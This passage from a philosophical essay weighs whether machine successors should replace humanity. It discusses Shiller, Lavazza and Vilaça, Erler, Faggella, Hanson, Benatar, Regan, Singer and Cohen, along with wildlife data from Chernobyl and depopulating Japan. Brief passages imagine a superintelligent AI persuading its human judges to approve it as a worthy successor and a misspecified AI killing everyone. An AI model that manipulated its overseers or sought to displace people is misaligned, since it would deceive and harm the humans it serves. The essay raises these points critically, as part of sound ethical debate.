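The remaining objection is that humanity adds to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than people do, and that humanity has been very bad for natural diversity. He also doubts that it would be fair to create beings with worse lives just to add variety. He suggests that if humanity does have value as a species, a token number of humans in small communities would preserve that value. With this suggestion, the argument supports drastically reducing the number of humans but no longer supports their extinction.

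Shiller ends by conceding that readers may treat his argument as a reductio, which discredits its own assumptions by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. Readers could deny that artificial minds are possible or that anyone could know they had been created. He considers this very reasonable, especially the doubt about knowing. But it doesn't answer the moral question, and better science might remove the doubt. Readers could also hold that humans have an irreplaceable value, though he thinks it would be ad hoc to say that this value is naturalness. Or they could hold that people owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few adherents.

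This list omits Shiller's second assumption, which may be the easiest to doubt. A designer who can make a conscious mind may still be unable to make a kind or contented one. Developers cannot yet choose an AI system's character nearly as freely as Shiller assumes, and if they created conscious minds with current methods, some of those minds might be miserable.

### What the same principle implies for wild animals

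In his paper's reply about diversity, Shiller writes that supporting a large artificial population on some of the Earth's resources and returning the rest to its natural state would be better than continuing on the present course. In a footnote, he considers a stronger thesis, that people should "eradicate all animal life on Earth" and give the remaining resources to artificial creatures as well. He calls this about as plausible as the thesis he defends, and adds that it would end the suffering of wild animals.

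Both conclusions follow from the principle that resources should go to whoever can turn them into the most well-being. In an invented example, the Earth's land is divided into 100 equal shares. A share produces 5 units of well-being if people use it and 10 if machines do. A wild share produces 1 unit if wild animals have good lives on the whole, or −1 if they have bad ones.

| Use of the land | Total if wild lives are good | Total if wild lives are bad |
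|---|---|---|
| People use 50 shares; 50 are wild | 300 | 200 |
| Machines use 40 shares; 60 are wild | 460 | 340 |
| Machines use all 100 shares | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Shiller says in the main text that the second row is better than the first, and he argues in the footnote that the third is better than both. The order is the same in both columns, so the case against wild animals does not depend on whether they suffer. It is enough that machines would do better on the same land. The argument for removing people because they use the planet inefficiently also applies to deer and frogs.

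Saving the wild land would require valuing a wild share at more than 10 for some reason other than the well-being of its animals. Shiller grants that something of value would be lost if identical artificial creatures took over the whole Earth, but he has trouble sympathizing with the view that natural diversity is worth more than artificial diversity. His point about humans would also apply to other species. If a token number is enough to preserve the value of a species, forty rhinoceroses in a paddock would be enough to preserve the value of theirs.

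This argument therefore gives little support to the forecast that successors would give land back to nature. Machines that followed Shiller's principle might leave forests alone while they had no use for the space, or while sunlight beyond the Earth was easier to collect, but they would have a moral reason to clear the forests as soon as that changed.

### Successors as a last resort

Someone can want successors without wanting humanity to end. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that people collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that humanity should be preserved. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who reasons that if nothing beyond the Earth has value, the extinction of life here might end all value in the universe. But if extinction became unavoidable, perhaps because of irreversible climate change or the spread of incurable viruses, Lavazza and Vilaça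 would want people to have something ready to carry on what was best in them.

Lavazza and Vilaça have in mind humanoid robots that copy particular people. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to replace her sick daughter with a robot and has it study the girl's behaviour. A successor would similarly learn a person's voice, memories, tastes and affections. It would probably not be conscious, so it would preserve only part of the value that extinction destroyed. But they think it could still behave morally and add to knowledge. It might even restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until conscious beings like humans existed again.

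There would not be enough robots to copy everyone, and people would disagree about whom to copy and which traits to keep. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether a society made up only of gentle, obedient Klaras would work, since toughness is sometimes useful. They would leave the selection to a machine-learning algorithm, which they hope would be less biased than experts and quicker to decide than a parliament. People could vote beforehand to rely on it. But somebody would have to tell the algorithm what a flourishing society is and choose its training data, and people would disagree about values again when making those choices.

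The philosopher Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, thinks the proposal accepts extinction too quickly. The money and effort that successors require might do more good if spent on preventing the catastrophe. He accepts that it would be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case, but he doubts this plan would work if AI itself were the danger. A hostile superintelligence would probably want the computers the successors ran on. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of successors might stop it. Erler answers that people who had built successors capable of this would already have solved AI safety, and those successors could save humanity.

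They had also suggested that an AI which killed everyone might itself count as a successor, since people would have made and educated it. Erler finds this unlikely because the AI in the usual scenarios is a powerful tool with a badly specified goal, and would preserve nothing of what is good in people. His example is a system that infects everyone with cancer in order to find a cure faster.

Erler also doubts whether unconscious successors would be worth having. He expects that few people would choose extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of everything, even if they played chess or the piano brilliantly while in that state. He concludes that the proposal makes more sense as a case for creating conscious AI.

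Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, reply that people can both try to prevent extinction and prepare successors. They add that an AI built to rescue humanity could also go wrong and make the threat worse, so the safety problem affects Erler's preferred course as much as theirs. On consciousness, they repeat that the robots' value would lie partly in the new life they might create, and they suggest that successors could be hybrids of electronics and lab-grown human brain tissue.

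The first of these replies does not answer part of Erler's point, since money spent on successors cannot be spent on vaccines. Their point about safety is fair, but it does not show how successors would survive an AI that people could not. The plan makes more sense for a slow disaster that AI did not cause. Even then, its value would depend heavily on whether robots could restart conscious life, and no scientist has created such life from chemicals.

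The proposal also offers little to other species. *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024), a reply to another critic, describes an Earth that has become completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. No forests would remain there for successors to protect. If some life did survive, successors might protect it from a large meteorite, which Lavazza and Vilaça say only humans could do today.

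### Worthy successors

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella thinks that creating successors to humanity is the purpose of advanced AI, not a last resort. WIRED's report on a symposium he organized, republished in part by the Center for Genetics and Society, gives his definition of a worthy successor as an intelligence so powerful and wise that one would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), the writer David Shapiro, who once held similar views, says that Faggella values "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life, and believes that people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

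Shapiro no longer agrees but finds the reasoning compelling. He points out that people are physical organisms with nothing magical about them, so there is no scientific reason they must remain superior to machines. He also cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who divides life into three stages: most organisms can change only by evolving, people can also learn, and machines could redesign their hardware as well. But greater ability does not by itself give anyone a right to take over, just as children don't have to make way for adults because adults can do more.

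Faggella avoids this problem by asking for wisdom as well as power in a successor. He discusses criteria for judging possible successors in London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor*. His podcast series also explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", according to The Trajectory's *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*.

The main weakness is that the argument is circular. An AI counts as worthy only if people would gladly hand it the future, so the claim that they would gladly hand the future to a worthy AI is true by definition. The hard part is recognizing such an AI, and people's approval is a poor test. A machine much cleverer than its judges might talk them into approving, like the AI that Torres imagines persuading everyone to stay childless. People also want different things, so an AI that one group would welcome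 might horrify another.

Consciousness is a more definite criterion, given in the title of *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, The Trajectory's interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees. Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. Consciousness would make the machines' welfare matter, but it alone could not justify replacing humanity, because a conscious machine could be cruel. Whales are probably conscious, and few people think that humanity must step aside for them.

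Even a wise successor would not have to replace humans. People could let it make the most important decisions and go on living under its guidance. Faggella's definition concerns who should determine the future, and concluding that humans should not be in that future would require a further argument.

### AI systems as descendants

Robin Hanson (2026), in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, argues that future AI systems count as humanity's descendants. He observes that evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even those unlike themselves, but to be wary of even similar rivals that live alongside them. He thinks people should regard AI much as most parents regard their children, whom they let inherit the house without first asking whether they will be wiser than their parents.

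Hanson means this literally. He says that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are later things that it causes, that resemble it, and that tend to cause more of the same. Genes are one way to pass on a resemblance, and culture is another. A novel that inspires similar novels has descendants in this sense. So does a pebble that someone kicks into other pebbles, although friction soon ends that lineage.

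The definition is very broad, so Hanson adds that descendants deserve more indulgence if they inherit more of one's features, need one's support more, do less harm to one's other descendants, and are more likely to spread widely in many circumstances. He thinks advanced AI will do well by these standards. It already absorbs as much of human culture as it can, and he regards DNA as a temporary way of storing what people are.

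One of Hanson's readers replied that calling machines descendants does not make people care about them. Parents love their children because of instinct and tradition, and neither has prepared them to love a machine, especially one that might end their biological line. This is the main weakness of Hanson's argument. He describes what evolved creatures tend to do, but little follows from that about what people should do. Dietrich's essay illustrates this, since he thinks some evolved tendencies are reason enough to replace the species.

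AI may also fail one of Hanson's own tests. If it crowded people out, it would harm their other descendants, their children and grandchildren. It would also be a rival, because people and AI systems would live side by side for decades and might compete for the same land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The habit that Hanson relies on also leads evolved creatures to indulge their descendants but not their ancestors. If AI systems had the same habit, they would favour the next generation of machines, but it would give them no reason to be generous to the people who made them. Other species would fare no better, since they would not be the machines' descendants either and would live on land that the machines might want.

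## Whether nature would gain from human extinction

Many arguments for letting machines replace humans assume that other species would do better without people. Nobody can test this on the whole Earth, but people have left some places, and ecologists have counted what lives there now.

### Wildlife at Chernobyl

After a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant exploded in 1986, the Soviet authorities moved 116,000 people out of 4,200 square kilometres. *Long-term census data reveal abundant wildlife populations at Chernobyl*, published in 2015, compares this exclusion zone with four uncontaminated nature reserves in the region. Elk, roe deer, red deer and wild boar were about as abundant in the zone as in the reserves, and wolves were more than seven times as abundant. Helicopter surveys showed that elk, roe deer and boar numbers rose in the first ten years after the accident. One of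 the researchers, quoted by the University of Georgia, attributes the animals' abundance to their freedom from hunting and habitat loss.

For *The Chornobyl Exclusion Zone as a wildlife refuge* (2026), Kudrenko, Bischof and colleagues placed 174 automatic cameras across northern Ukraine, half in the Ukrainian part of the exclusion zone and half in smaller reserves, national parks and unprotected land. By their counts, the cameras in the zone took 19,676 photographs of wild mammals, about 3.5 times as many as the others. People appeared in 20 photographs inside the zone and 3,689 outside it.

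The photographs are only a rough guide to numbers, because one animal can walk past a camera many times (ScienceAlert, 2026). Red deer account for 60% of the zone's photographs, and without them its lead shrinks from 3.5 times to about 1.6 times. Kudrenko and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to estimate what share of sites each species occupied, allowing for animals that the cameras missed. They estimated that lynx occupied 74% of sites in the zone and 19% in two of the smaller reserves. But cameras photographed lynx at only 8 of the zone's 87 sites, so the 74% depends heavily on the model. The estimates for wolves varied little from place to place, between 57% and 63%, though a wolf population can grow a great deal without spreading to new sites.

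The small reserves did no better than the unprotected land around them. Kudrenko and colleagues conclude that reserves work best when they are large, unbroken and strictly closed to people.

Radiation complicates the comparison. Beaugelin-Seiller, Garnier-Laplace and colleagues (2020), in *Dose reconstruction supports the interpretation of decreased abundance of mammals*, reanalysed a February 2009 count of animal tracks in snow. They estimated radiation doses for 12 species at 145 places in and near the zone, and found fewer mammals where doses were higher. The zone as a whole could still have plenty of mammals, since the census compared it with other reserves, while the track count compared more and less radioactive places. Timothy Mousseau, who worked on the track study, told ABC News that the animals were doing "quite well" despite the harm from radiation (Jacobo, 2026, *Large mammals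 are 'thriving' in the Chernobyl exclusion zone, scientists say*). If radiation does reduce their numbers, large mammals might gain even more from people abandoning uncontaminated land.

Smaller animals may have fared worse. *Unusual evolution of tree frog populations in the Chernobyl exclusion zone* cites studies that found fewer birds and insects in the zone, and says the accident's long-term effects are still disputed.

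Chernobyl also still has people managing it. Conservationists released 23 Przewalski's horses there in 1998 and 1999, and the herd had grown to about 120 by 2021. Guards keep visitors out, and the law forbids hunting. So the zone shows what happens when people leave an area and other people then protect it. Human extinction would remove the guards, but also the people they keep out.

### Wildlife in Japan's emptying countryside

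Japan's population has been shrinking since about 2010, and many rural districts began to empty decades earlier. *Biodiversity change under human depopulation in Japan* (Uchida, Matanle and colleagues, 2025) examined 158 sites in landscapes that mix rice fields, ponds, woods and villages. It compared surveys of birds, butterflies, fireflies, frogs' eggs and plants, covering 5 to 17 years from 2004, with changes in the human population of the ten-kilometre square around each site. The surrounding population had fallen at 64 sites, risen at 43 and shown no clear trend at 51.

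Where the human population was falling, every group of organisms declined except non-native plants, and most declined faster than in places with stable or growing populations. Where the human population was growing, birds and one kind of firefly declined, but butterflies and native plants increased. Wildlife was most stable where the human population was stable.

These are average trends, and individual sites varied widely. Across all sites, regardless of population, butterfly numbers rose at 16 and fell at 15, while the number of native plant species rose at 45 and fell at 38. Bird numbers fell at 29 sites, rose at 12, and showed no clear trend at the other 41. The study is also observational, so something other than depopulation could have caused part of the decline.

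Uchida and colleagues have a plausible explanation, however. Farmers have grown rice in Japan for up to 3,000 years, and many species have come to depend on their work. Farmers flood fields, where frogs and fireflies breed, and cut grass and thin woods, which lets in light for butterflies and wild flowers. When a farmer stops, the field may dry out and fill with tall goldenrod, an invasive plant.

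The land also did not simply go back to nature when people left. Built-up land expanded around 17 of the 64 sites that were losing people and contracted around none, while forest expanded around only 10. By 2023 Japan had more than nine million empty homes, but few owners demolish them, because demolition is expensive and can raise the tax on the land. Developers buy up farmland for roads, car parks and shopping malls, and some of the remaining farms merge into larger ones that grow vegetables under plastic.

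Fewer people may not mean less pressure on land elsewhere. Barrahmoune and Matanle (2026), in *Changes in Japan's food consumption footprints under human depopulation*, found that the total environmental footprint of Japan's food stayed about the same between 2008 and 2022, because the footprint per person grew as the population shrank. This counts against the hope that a slow decline in population would automatically help nature, but not against the claim that extinction would, since extinction would end human food consumption entirely.

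### Abandoned land and land still in use

Differences in how people left help reconcile the two sets of findings. At Chernobyl, nearly everyone left at once, and farming, logging and hunting largely stopped. In rural Japan, people leave one household at a time, and those who remain go on using the land, often more intensively. Uchida and colleagues draw this contrast themselves.

Kudrenko and colleagues counted only mammals, while Uchida and colleagues left mammals out because the surveyors had changed how they used their cameras, and also left out land that people had never visibly disturbed. If everyone left a Japanese valley for good, boar and deer might multiply while its fireflies disappeared. Boar did multiply in the area that Japan evacuated after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, according to *Introgression dynamics from invasive pigs into wild boar*. Birds in Japan already show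 a similar split. *Effects of human depopulation and warming climate on bird populations in Japan* reports that species confined to forests increased moderately, while those that need open country declined, and declined faster near abandoned farms.

Human extinction would have much larger effects than either case, because it would also end ocean fishing and the clearing of tropical forest. Most wild species would probably gain, but some would lose, and not only those in rice fields. The kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, survives mainly on islands that people keep free of stoats and other introduced predators. Without people, a stoat that swam to one of those islands could kill many of the remaining kakapo.

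None of this evidence shows how wildlife would fare on land that machines had taken over. The elk at Chernobyl do well because people hardly use the land. Machine successors would use some land for mines, factories and power stations. They would not shoot elk or keep cattle, so they might do less harm than people on land they left unbuilt, but they might build on much more of it. The Japanese findings are a closer comparison, because much of the land there stayed in use as the number of people fell, and wildlife kept declining. But people were still the ones using that land. No industry that machines run for themselves exists, so nobody has been able to study how wildlife fares around one.

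### The last man

Even if most wild species would gain from human extinction, it would be unclear why that mattered if nobody was left to enjoy or depend on them.

The philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, addressed this question in 1973 with a thought experiment, which Lamb (2018) quotes in full in *The Last Man*. The last person alive after the collapse of the world sets about "eliminating, as far as he can, every living thing, animal or plant", and can do it painlessly. Routley thought this was plainly wrong, although it harms no other human being, then or later.

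He argued against the principle, which he took to be central to Western ethics, that people may do as they like provided they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man keeps to this principle, so if his act is still wrong, the principle is false, and ethics must have room for some reason to protect nature that does not depend on human interests.

Lamb points out that the example establishes little beyond that. It does not show that trees have rights, because it can be wrong to damage something that has no right to be left alone. It also does not show why the destruction is wrong. One possible answer is that living things have intrinsic value, meaning value that does not come from their usefulness to anyone else. Another, which the philosopher Thomas Hill proposed for similar cases in 1983, is that wanton destruction reveals a bad character. If Hill is right, the wrong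 lies mostly in the last man's character, and it might not matter if a volcano destroyed the same forest after everyone was dead.

The example also mixes animals with plants. An animal that dies painlessly may still lose a good life, so many people who value only well-being would object to killing it. A better test of whether forests matter in themselves is a case where the last man destroys a forest with no conscious creatures in it. Fewer people are sure what to think about that case.

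G. E. Moore had posed a purer test in 1903. He imagined two worlds that nobody could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and argued that it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. He was answering Sidgwick, who thought it would not be rational to create natural beauty that no one would ever contemplate. By 1942 Moore had come to hold something close to Sidgwick's view, that nothing could be good unless somebody experienced something.

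If Routley is right, a living Earth without people would be worth having. That makes the environmental case for extinction coherent, but it doesn't show that extinction would be better. Someone could condemn the last man for destroying the living world and still think the best Earth has both forests and people.

### Three environmental cases against humanity

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement thinks the Earth would be better without people. Les Knight, an American teacher, named the movement in 1991. Its motto is "May we live long and die out". Knight wants everyone to choose to have no more children so that other species can recover, and he opposes killing and compulsion. He also expects life to improve for the remaining people as their numbers fall. The movement faces the same difficulty as Shiller's proposal: the people who decline to take part will have all the children.

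Benatar's argument concerns duty. He is better known for arguing that coming into existence is always a harm to the person who does so, but he added a separate "misanthropic argument" in 2015:

1. There is a presumptive duty not to bring into existence new members of a species that causes, and will probably go on causing, vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
2. Humans cause vast amounts of pain, suffering and death.
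3. Therefore there is a presumptive duty not to bring new humans into existence.

"Presumptive" means that other considerations could outweigh the duty. Benatar's evidence includes the harm people do to one another, to the environment, and to the tens of billions of animals they slaughter each year. His conclusion is about having children, though humans would go extinct if everyone did their duty. He could reach that conclusion without valuing ecosystems.

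The first premise is about species, so it is only a rough guide to how much harm a particular child will do. Most children will never commit murder, but many will eat several thousand chickens over their lifetimes. A couple who raised a vegan child with few possessions could argue that their child is being judged by other people's behaviour. Benatar can answer that nobody can guarantee how a child will turn out, and that even considerate people do some harm.

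The premise would also apply to successors, so a machine species that caused vast suffering would fall under the same duty. Benatar's other argument counts against creating any conscious machine, however gentle. He offers no support for replacing humanity with something better.

The philosopher Todd May reached a more hesitant conclusion in the New York Times in December 2018. In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, he argues that it would be, but that it might still make the world better. People are destroying habitats, changing the climate and raising animals in miserable conditions on factory farms. But only people make art and science, and much that is valuable would vanish with them. May asks how many human lives one should sacrifice to save the works of Shakespeare, and thinks that even one would be too many. If culture is not worth one human life, it may not be worth the suffering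 of billions of animals either.

May does not conclude that anyone should die. He thinks that would be too much to ask of people who already have plans and attachments, and that the harder question is whether to bring more people into being. He also doesn't claim to know that extinction would be better on balance. May is judging the value of an outcome, while Benatar is arguing about what prospective parents owe and Knight is proposing a plan. One can accept any of these positions and reject the other two. May's Shakespeare test also has a weakness. Most people refuse to kill one person for almost any benefit, which may reflect a rule against killing and doesn't show how much Shakespeare is worth compared with the suffering of chickens.

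### The charge of ecofascism

If forests and species matter more than individuals, it is hard to see why human extinction should be voluntary. This worry arose over the land ethic, which the philosopher J. Baird Callicott developed from the work of the American forester Aldo Leopold. Leopold held that an action is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", meaning the soil, water, plants and animals of a place together. Callicott at first held that people had a duty to cull deer if protecting this community required it. Peped's *Extract 1* points out that the same reasoning applies to individual humans, because they belong to the community too. In 1983 the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan called this disregard for the individual "environmental fascism".

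Callicott answered that the land ethic adds to older human obligations without cancelling them. People belong to several communities, including families and nations, and each creates duties. He proposed two principles for settling conflicts between these duties, which *On Callicott's Second-Order Principles* (2005) sets out. Duties to more venerable and intimate communities come before duties to newer and more impersonal ones, and stronger interests come before weaker ones. In one of his examples, loggers' jobs depend on cutting down an ancient forest. The first principle favours the loggers, but the second overrules it, because a species' survival is a stronger interest than a particular job. Killing the loggers to save the forest would violate both principles, since it would breach a duty to a closer community and thwart an interest at least as strong.

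This rules out a massacre, but the principles are loose. *On Callicott's Second-Order Principles* objects that Callicott never clearly explains how to identify and compare communities. For example, the community of living things is far older than any nation but less intimate, so it is unclear which is more "venerable". *Inherit the Wasteland* reports that critics also think a theory may no longer put ecological wholes first if it borrows rules from elsewhere to protect individuals. Without those rules, they argue, it must accept that the whole can override important human interests.

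The charge does not fit Knight or Benatar well, since neither wants to kill or coerce anyone, and Benatar argues from the suffering of individuals. The charge does fit anyone who would let machines displace people for the good of the biosphere. Callicott's principles probably forbid that too. They are less clear about a free decision to have no children, which sacrifices no one's life but may disappoint people who very much want a family.

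### Whether a harmful species can change

Unlike an asteroid, people can choose to do less harm, and sometimes they have. Most countries stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, and several whale populations have grown a great deal since. The Ukrainian reserves where Kudrenko and colleagues put their cameras exist because people decided to restrict themselves, even if some are too small to do much good.

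This reply challenges the words "will probably go on causing" in Benatar's first premise. He doubts that people will improve enough, or soon, and history offers plenty of evidence for his view. But his remedy requires a bigger change than the reforms he thinks unlikely. Persuading eight billion people to stop eating meat would be extremely difficult, though probably easier than persuading them all to have no children. Anyone influential enough to do the latter could end factory farming and protect half the planet without human extinction.

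Knight can reply that his proposal does not need everyone to take part, because each couple who remain childless reduce the number of future consumers whatever other people do. That is a fair argument for smaller families but a weaker one for extinction. The last few thousand people on Earth would do very little ecological damage, so the case for their having no children would have to rest on something else. Many philosophers also think that humanity has reasons to continue that do not depend on its ecological record.

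### When nature itself is the problem

Everything so far assumes that more wildlife is good. People who care mainly about the suffering of individual animals have reason to doubt it.

A female frog may lay about a thousand eggs. If the number of frogs stays steady and she breeds only once, on average two of her young will live to breed and the other 998 will die before then, most of them very early. They starve, dry out, fall ill or are eaten. Many fish and insects produce far more young. If those short lives contain more pain than pleasure, there may be much more suffering than happiness in the wild.

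Suppose each surviving frog has a life worth 100 units of well-being, and each early death subtracts one unit. A brood with two survivors and 998 early deaths then has a total of 200 − 998, or −798. If each early death subtracts only a tenth of a unit, the total is about +100. Eggs almost certainly feel nothing, but nobody knows how much a tadpole feels, so nobody knows whether the total is positive or negative.

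The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that we should expect evolution to produce more suffering than enjoyment. In 2019 he and Zach Groff reported a mistake in the original model and concluded that either could outweigh the other. This makes the pessimistic view less certain, though its critics have not shown that enjoyment outweighs suffering.

If the gloomy view is right, it reverses the environmental verdict. The drop in frogs' eggs in the Japanese surveys would be a gain rather than a loss, because each missing clump means hundreds fewer painful deaths. More wolves at Chernobyl mean more elk brought down alive. People may have reduced total suffering by turning wild land into fields and towns, in which case their extinction would let it rise again. Even Routley's last man, who kills painlessly, might benefit the animals. Shiller's footnote about ending animal life draws on the same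 concern.

Human extinction would end factory farming, which causes suffering that is much better documented than that of tadpoles. It would also remove the only species that might some day relieve the suffering of wild animals, such as by vaccinating them or controlling their fertility. People already vaccinate wild foxes against rabies, although mainly to protect themselves and their dogs. Someone who cares only about suffering therefore has to weigh the certain benefit to farmed animals against an unknown and possibly enormous effect on wild ones.

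Someone who values wild species for their own sake can accept that frogs suffer and still want frogs to exist. But someone who wants humanity to die out for the sake of other creatures needs to decide whether "other creatures" means species or individual animals.

### Two movements that welcome a world without people

In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the critic Adam Kirsch pairs environmentalists who look forward to human extinction with transhumanists, who hope technology will carry minds beyond the human body. He calls the first group "Anthropocene antihumanists", after the proposed name for the geological age in which people dominate the Earth. Two theologians, a philosopher and a legal scholar respond to the book in Commonweal's symposium *Better Off Without Us?* (2023).

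According to Kirsch, antihumanists and transhumanists both welcome the end of humanity's reign, but antihumanists condemn technology while transhumanists embrace it. According to Commonweal, transhumanists think reason is the most valuable thing in people and want machines to carry it to the farthest parts of the universe. Antihumanists think that what is most valuable existed before people and would do better without them.

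Antihumanists and transhumanists agree that humans should go, but disagree about what should happen next. An antihumanist wants the land to go back to elk and frogs. A transhumanist wants intelligence to grow, which takes energy and materials, and if it grows on Earth it will compete with wildlife for them. Dietrich tries to satisfy both by proposing machines that think better than people and treat other life as equal to their own. This could work only if the machines used little of the Earth or expanded elsewhere. Otherwise the antihumanist would have exchanged one dominant species for another that might be harder to remove.

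In the symposium, the philosopher Nolen Gertz objects that both movements weaken social responsibility and embolden the people who are destroying the planet. The danger is easier to see in someone who excuses today's pollution because they expect a better species to replace humans than in Knight's volunteers, who are giving up having children for the sake of the planet.

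## Moral arguments that replacement loses something of value

Even if human extinction benefited wild species and machines led happier lives than people, replacement could still destroy something that these gains did not make up for. Some philosophers locate this loss in the individuals who would die, others in humanity as a whole. The difference matters in practice because a machine that killed everyone would commit a different wrong from a society that freely chose to have no more children, and some objections to the first do not apply to the second.

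### Individuals as containers of welfare

Tom Regan, who accused Callicott of environmental fascism, thought that utilitarians such as Singer also failed to value individuals. He compared their idea of a person or animal to a cup. The cup can hold sweet or bitter liquid, meaning pleasure or pain, and only the liquid has value. A utilitarian of this kind has no objection in principle to smashing a cup if another cup will then hold as much sweet liquid. Regan thought the cup had value too:

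1. Every "subject-of-a-life" has inherent value, and all of them have it equally.
2. Killing such a being because a replacement would be happier treats it as a mere container.
3. Therefore it is wrong to kill it for that reason, however happy the replacement would be.

According to *Introduction to Part One*, from an anthology on animal ethics, Regan extended Kant's concern for rational beings to any creature with desires, feelings and a psychological identity over time, so that there is "someone home". A conscious digital mind could meet this test, and on Regan's view it would then also be wrong to discard it for a better one.

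Singer himself uses the word "receptacles" to describe how the total view seems to treat sentient beings, but he warns against taking the metaphor too seriously. He notes that pleasure, unlike liquid in a cup, can't exist without somebody to feel it. This is true, but it doesn't answer Regan's objection, because the total view still allows one happy being to replace another.

Singer's main defence is his exemption for self-aware beings, who want to go on living. In a reply to readers published by the National Humanities Center (2011), he explains that the exemption rules out killing a being to make room for another whose life will be equally good. It does not show that killing is unjustifiable when the replacement would have a much better life. This limit hardly matters for farm animals, since one pig's life is much like the next one's. But machine successors are supposed to have much better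 lives than people, so the exemption does not show that replacing people with them would be wrong.

The loss also depends on how self-aware a being is. Abolitionist Approach's *Challenging Peter Singer's Paternity Claim* (2016) quotes Singer's view that animals are not self-aware "to anything like the extent that humans normally are", and objects to the moral ranking that results. Such a ranking could also place some beings above people. If a digital mind remembered every day of its life and planned for the next ten thousand years, its interest in living might count for more than a person's.

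Regan avoids this by giving all subjects-of-a-life equal value, but the problem returns in one of his examples. Four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can keep only four of them alive. Regan would put the dog overboard, and would do the same with a million dogs, because a dog loses fewer possible satisfactions by dying than a person does. If there were ever too little energy to keep both people and digital minds alive, the same reasoning might favour the digital minds. Regan would still forbid anyone to create such an emergency on purpose.

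Neither philosopher's argument protects people who are never born, because someone who is never conceived has no desires to thwart and is not the subject of a life. *Peter Singer on why persons are irreplaceable* (Persson, 1995) describes a combination of views that Singer once suggested and later dropped, which applied the total view to beings without self-awareness and the prior existence view to those with it. Even that combination would have made persons irreplaceable only once they existed. Regan's objection therefore counts against a massacre, and probably also against a market that prices people out of food, but not against Shiller's proposal, in which people have artificial children instead of human ones.

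### Keeping what already has value

An argument by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen does apply to this case. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much value it has. They can also value it for its place in their own lives. Cohen had used the same eraser since he became a lecturer in 1963, and he would have hated to lose it even if he could have had an identical one.

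Suppose a museum owns a painting worth 100, and a machine can dissolve it and use the pigments to make a painting worth 105. A curator who cares only about the total value in the museum will use the machine. If next year's machine can make a painting worth 110, the curator will use that too. The museum's total value rises each time, but each painting is destroyed to make the next. If humanity is valuable in the way the first painting is, there is a reason not to replace humanity with something slightly better. Once the successors existed, the same reason would count against replacing them.

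People may hesitate because of the painting's history rather than its mere existence. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. The old painting would then be worth more than 105. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) also argues that Cohen's cases do not favour his view over ordinary theories of value, but it adds a case, Mirrored Histories, that does favour his view for anyone who shares his attitude. This dispute makes little difference for humanity at first, since humanity has a long history and a new machine has almost none. But if history is what counts, an AI that carried on human culture might inherit some of the value.

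Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains the bias psychologically. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and breaking an attachment hurts. This gives a good reason to spare things that people love, but only while those people exist. If the last generation no longer minded humanity ending, Quigley's account would give it no reason to keep humanity going. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to justify conservation without relying on attachment, arguing that certain properties of a thing are directly a reason to conserve it. That would also answer the suspicion that the bias Cohen describes is just status quo bias, the habit of preferring whatever one is used to.

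Cohen did not say how much better a replacement would have to be. In a passage quoted in *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), he tells readers not to expect him to weigh this truth against others that conflict with it. Quigley describes the view as covering replacements that are "(somewhat) more valuable", which suggests that it permits replacement when the gain is large.

Suppose the human line counts for 25% more because it already exists. In the earlier example, the bonus raises the ten children's total from 500 good years to 625, more than the ten digital minds' 600, so people should have children. But eleven digital minds would have 660 good years, so with just one more copy, people should create the digital minds instead. To outweigh any number of copies, Cohen's reason would have to work more like McMahan's constraint against killing than like a percentage bonus.

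Cohen's reason for keeping existing valuable things also applies to whales and old forests. Unlike Shiller's principle, his view gives machines a reason to leave a forest standing even when they could get more well-being out of the land. It gives people that reason too, and an environmentalist could use it to argue against humanity, one valuable thing that is destroying thousands of others. If the only choice were between humanity and most other species, Cohen's view would not settle it, but people could keep far more of both by changing how they farm and fish. His view also doesn't always favour wild land, because Japan's rice fields and their fireflies have existing value too, even where a forest growing back in their place might hold more species.

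Cohen's argument concerns what disappears, not whether anyone is wronged, so it applies even to a unanimous decision to have no children. It applies less clearly to successors who are modified humans, because humanity might survive changes to its genes as a cathedral can survive centuries of repairs to its stonework.

### What the living lose when humanity has no future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that human extinction would damage the lives of people who died before it happened. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects most people would be horrified and lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher whose work might produce a cure in 50 years would have little reason to continue.

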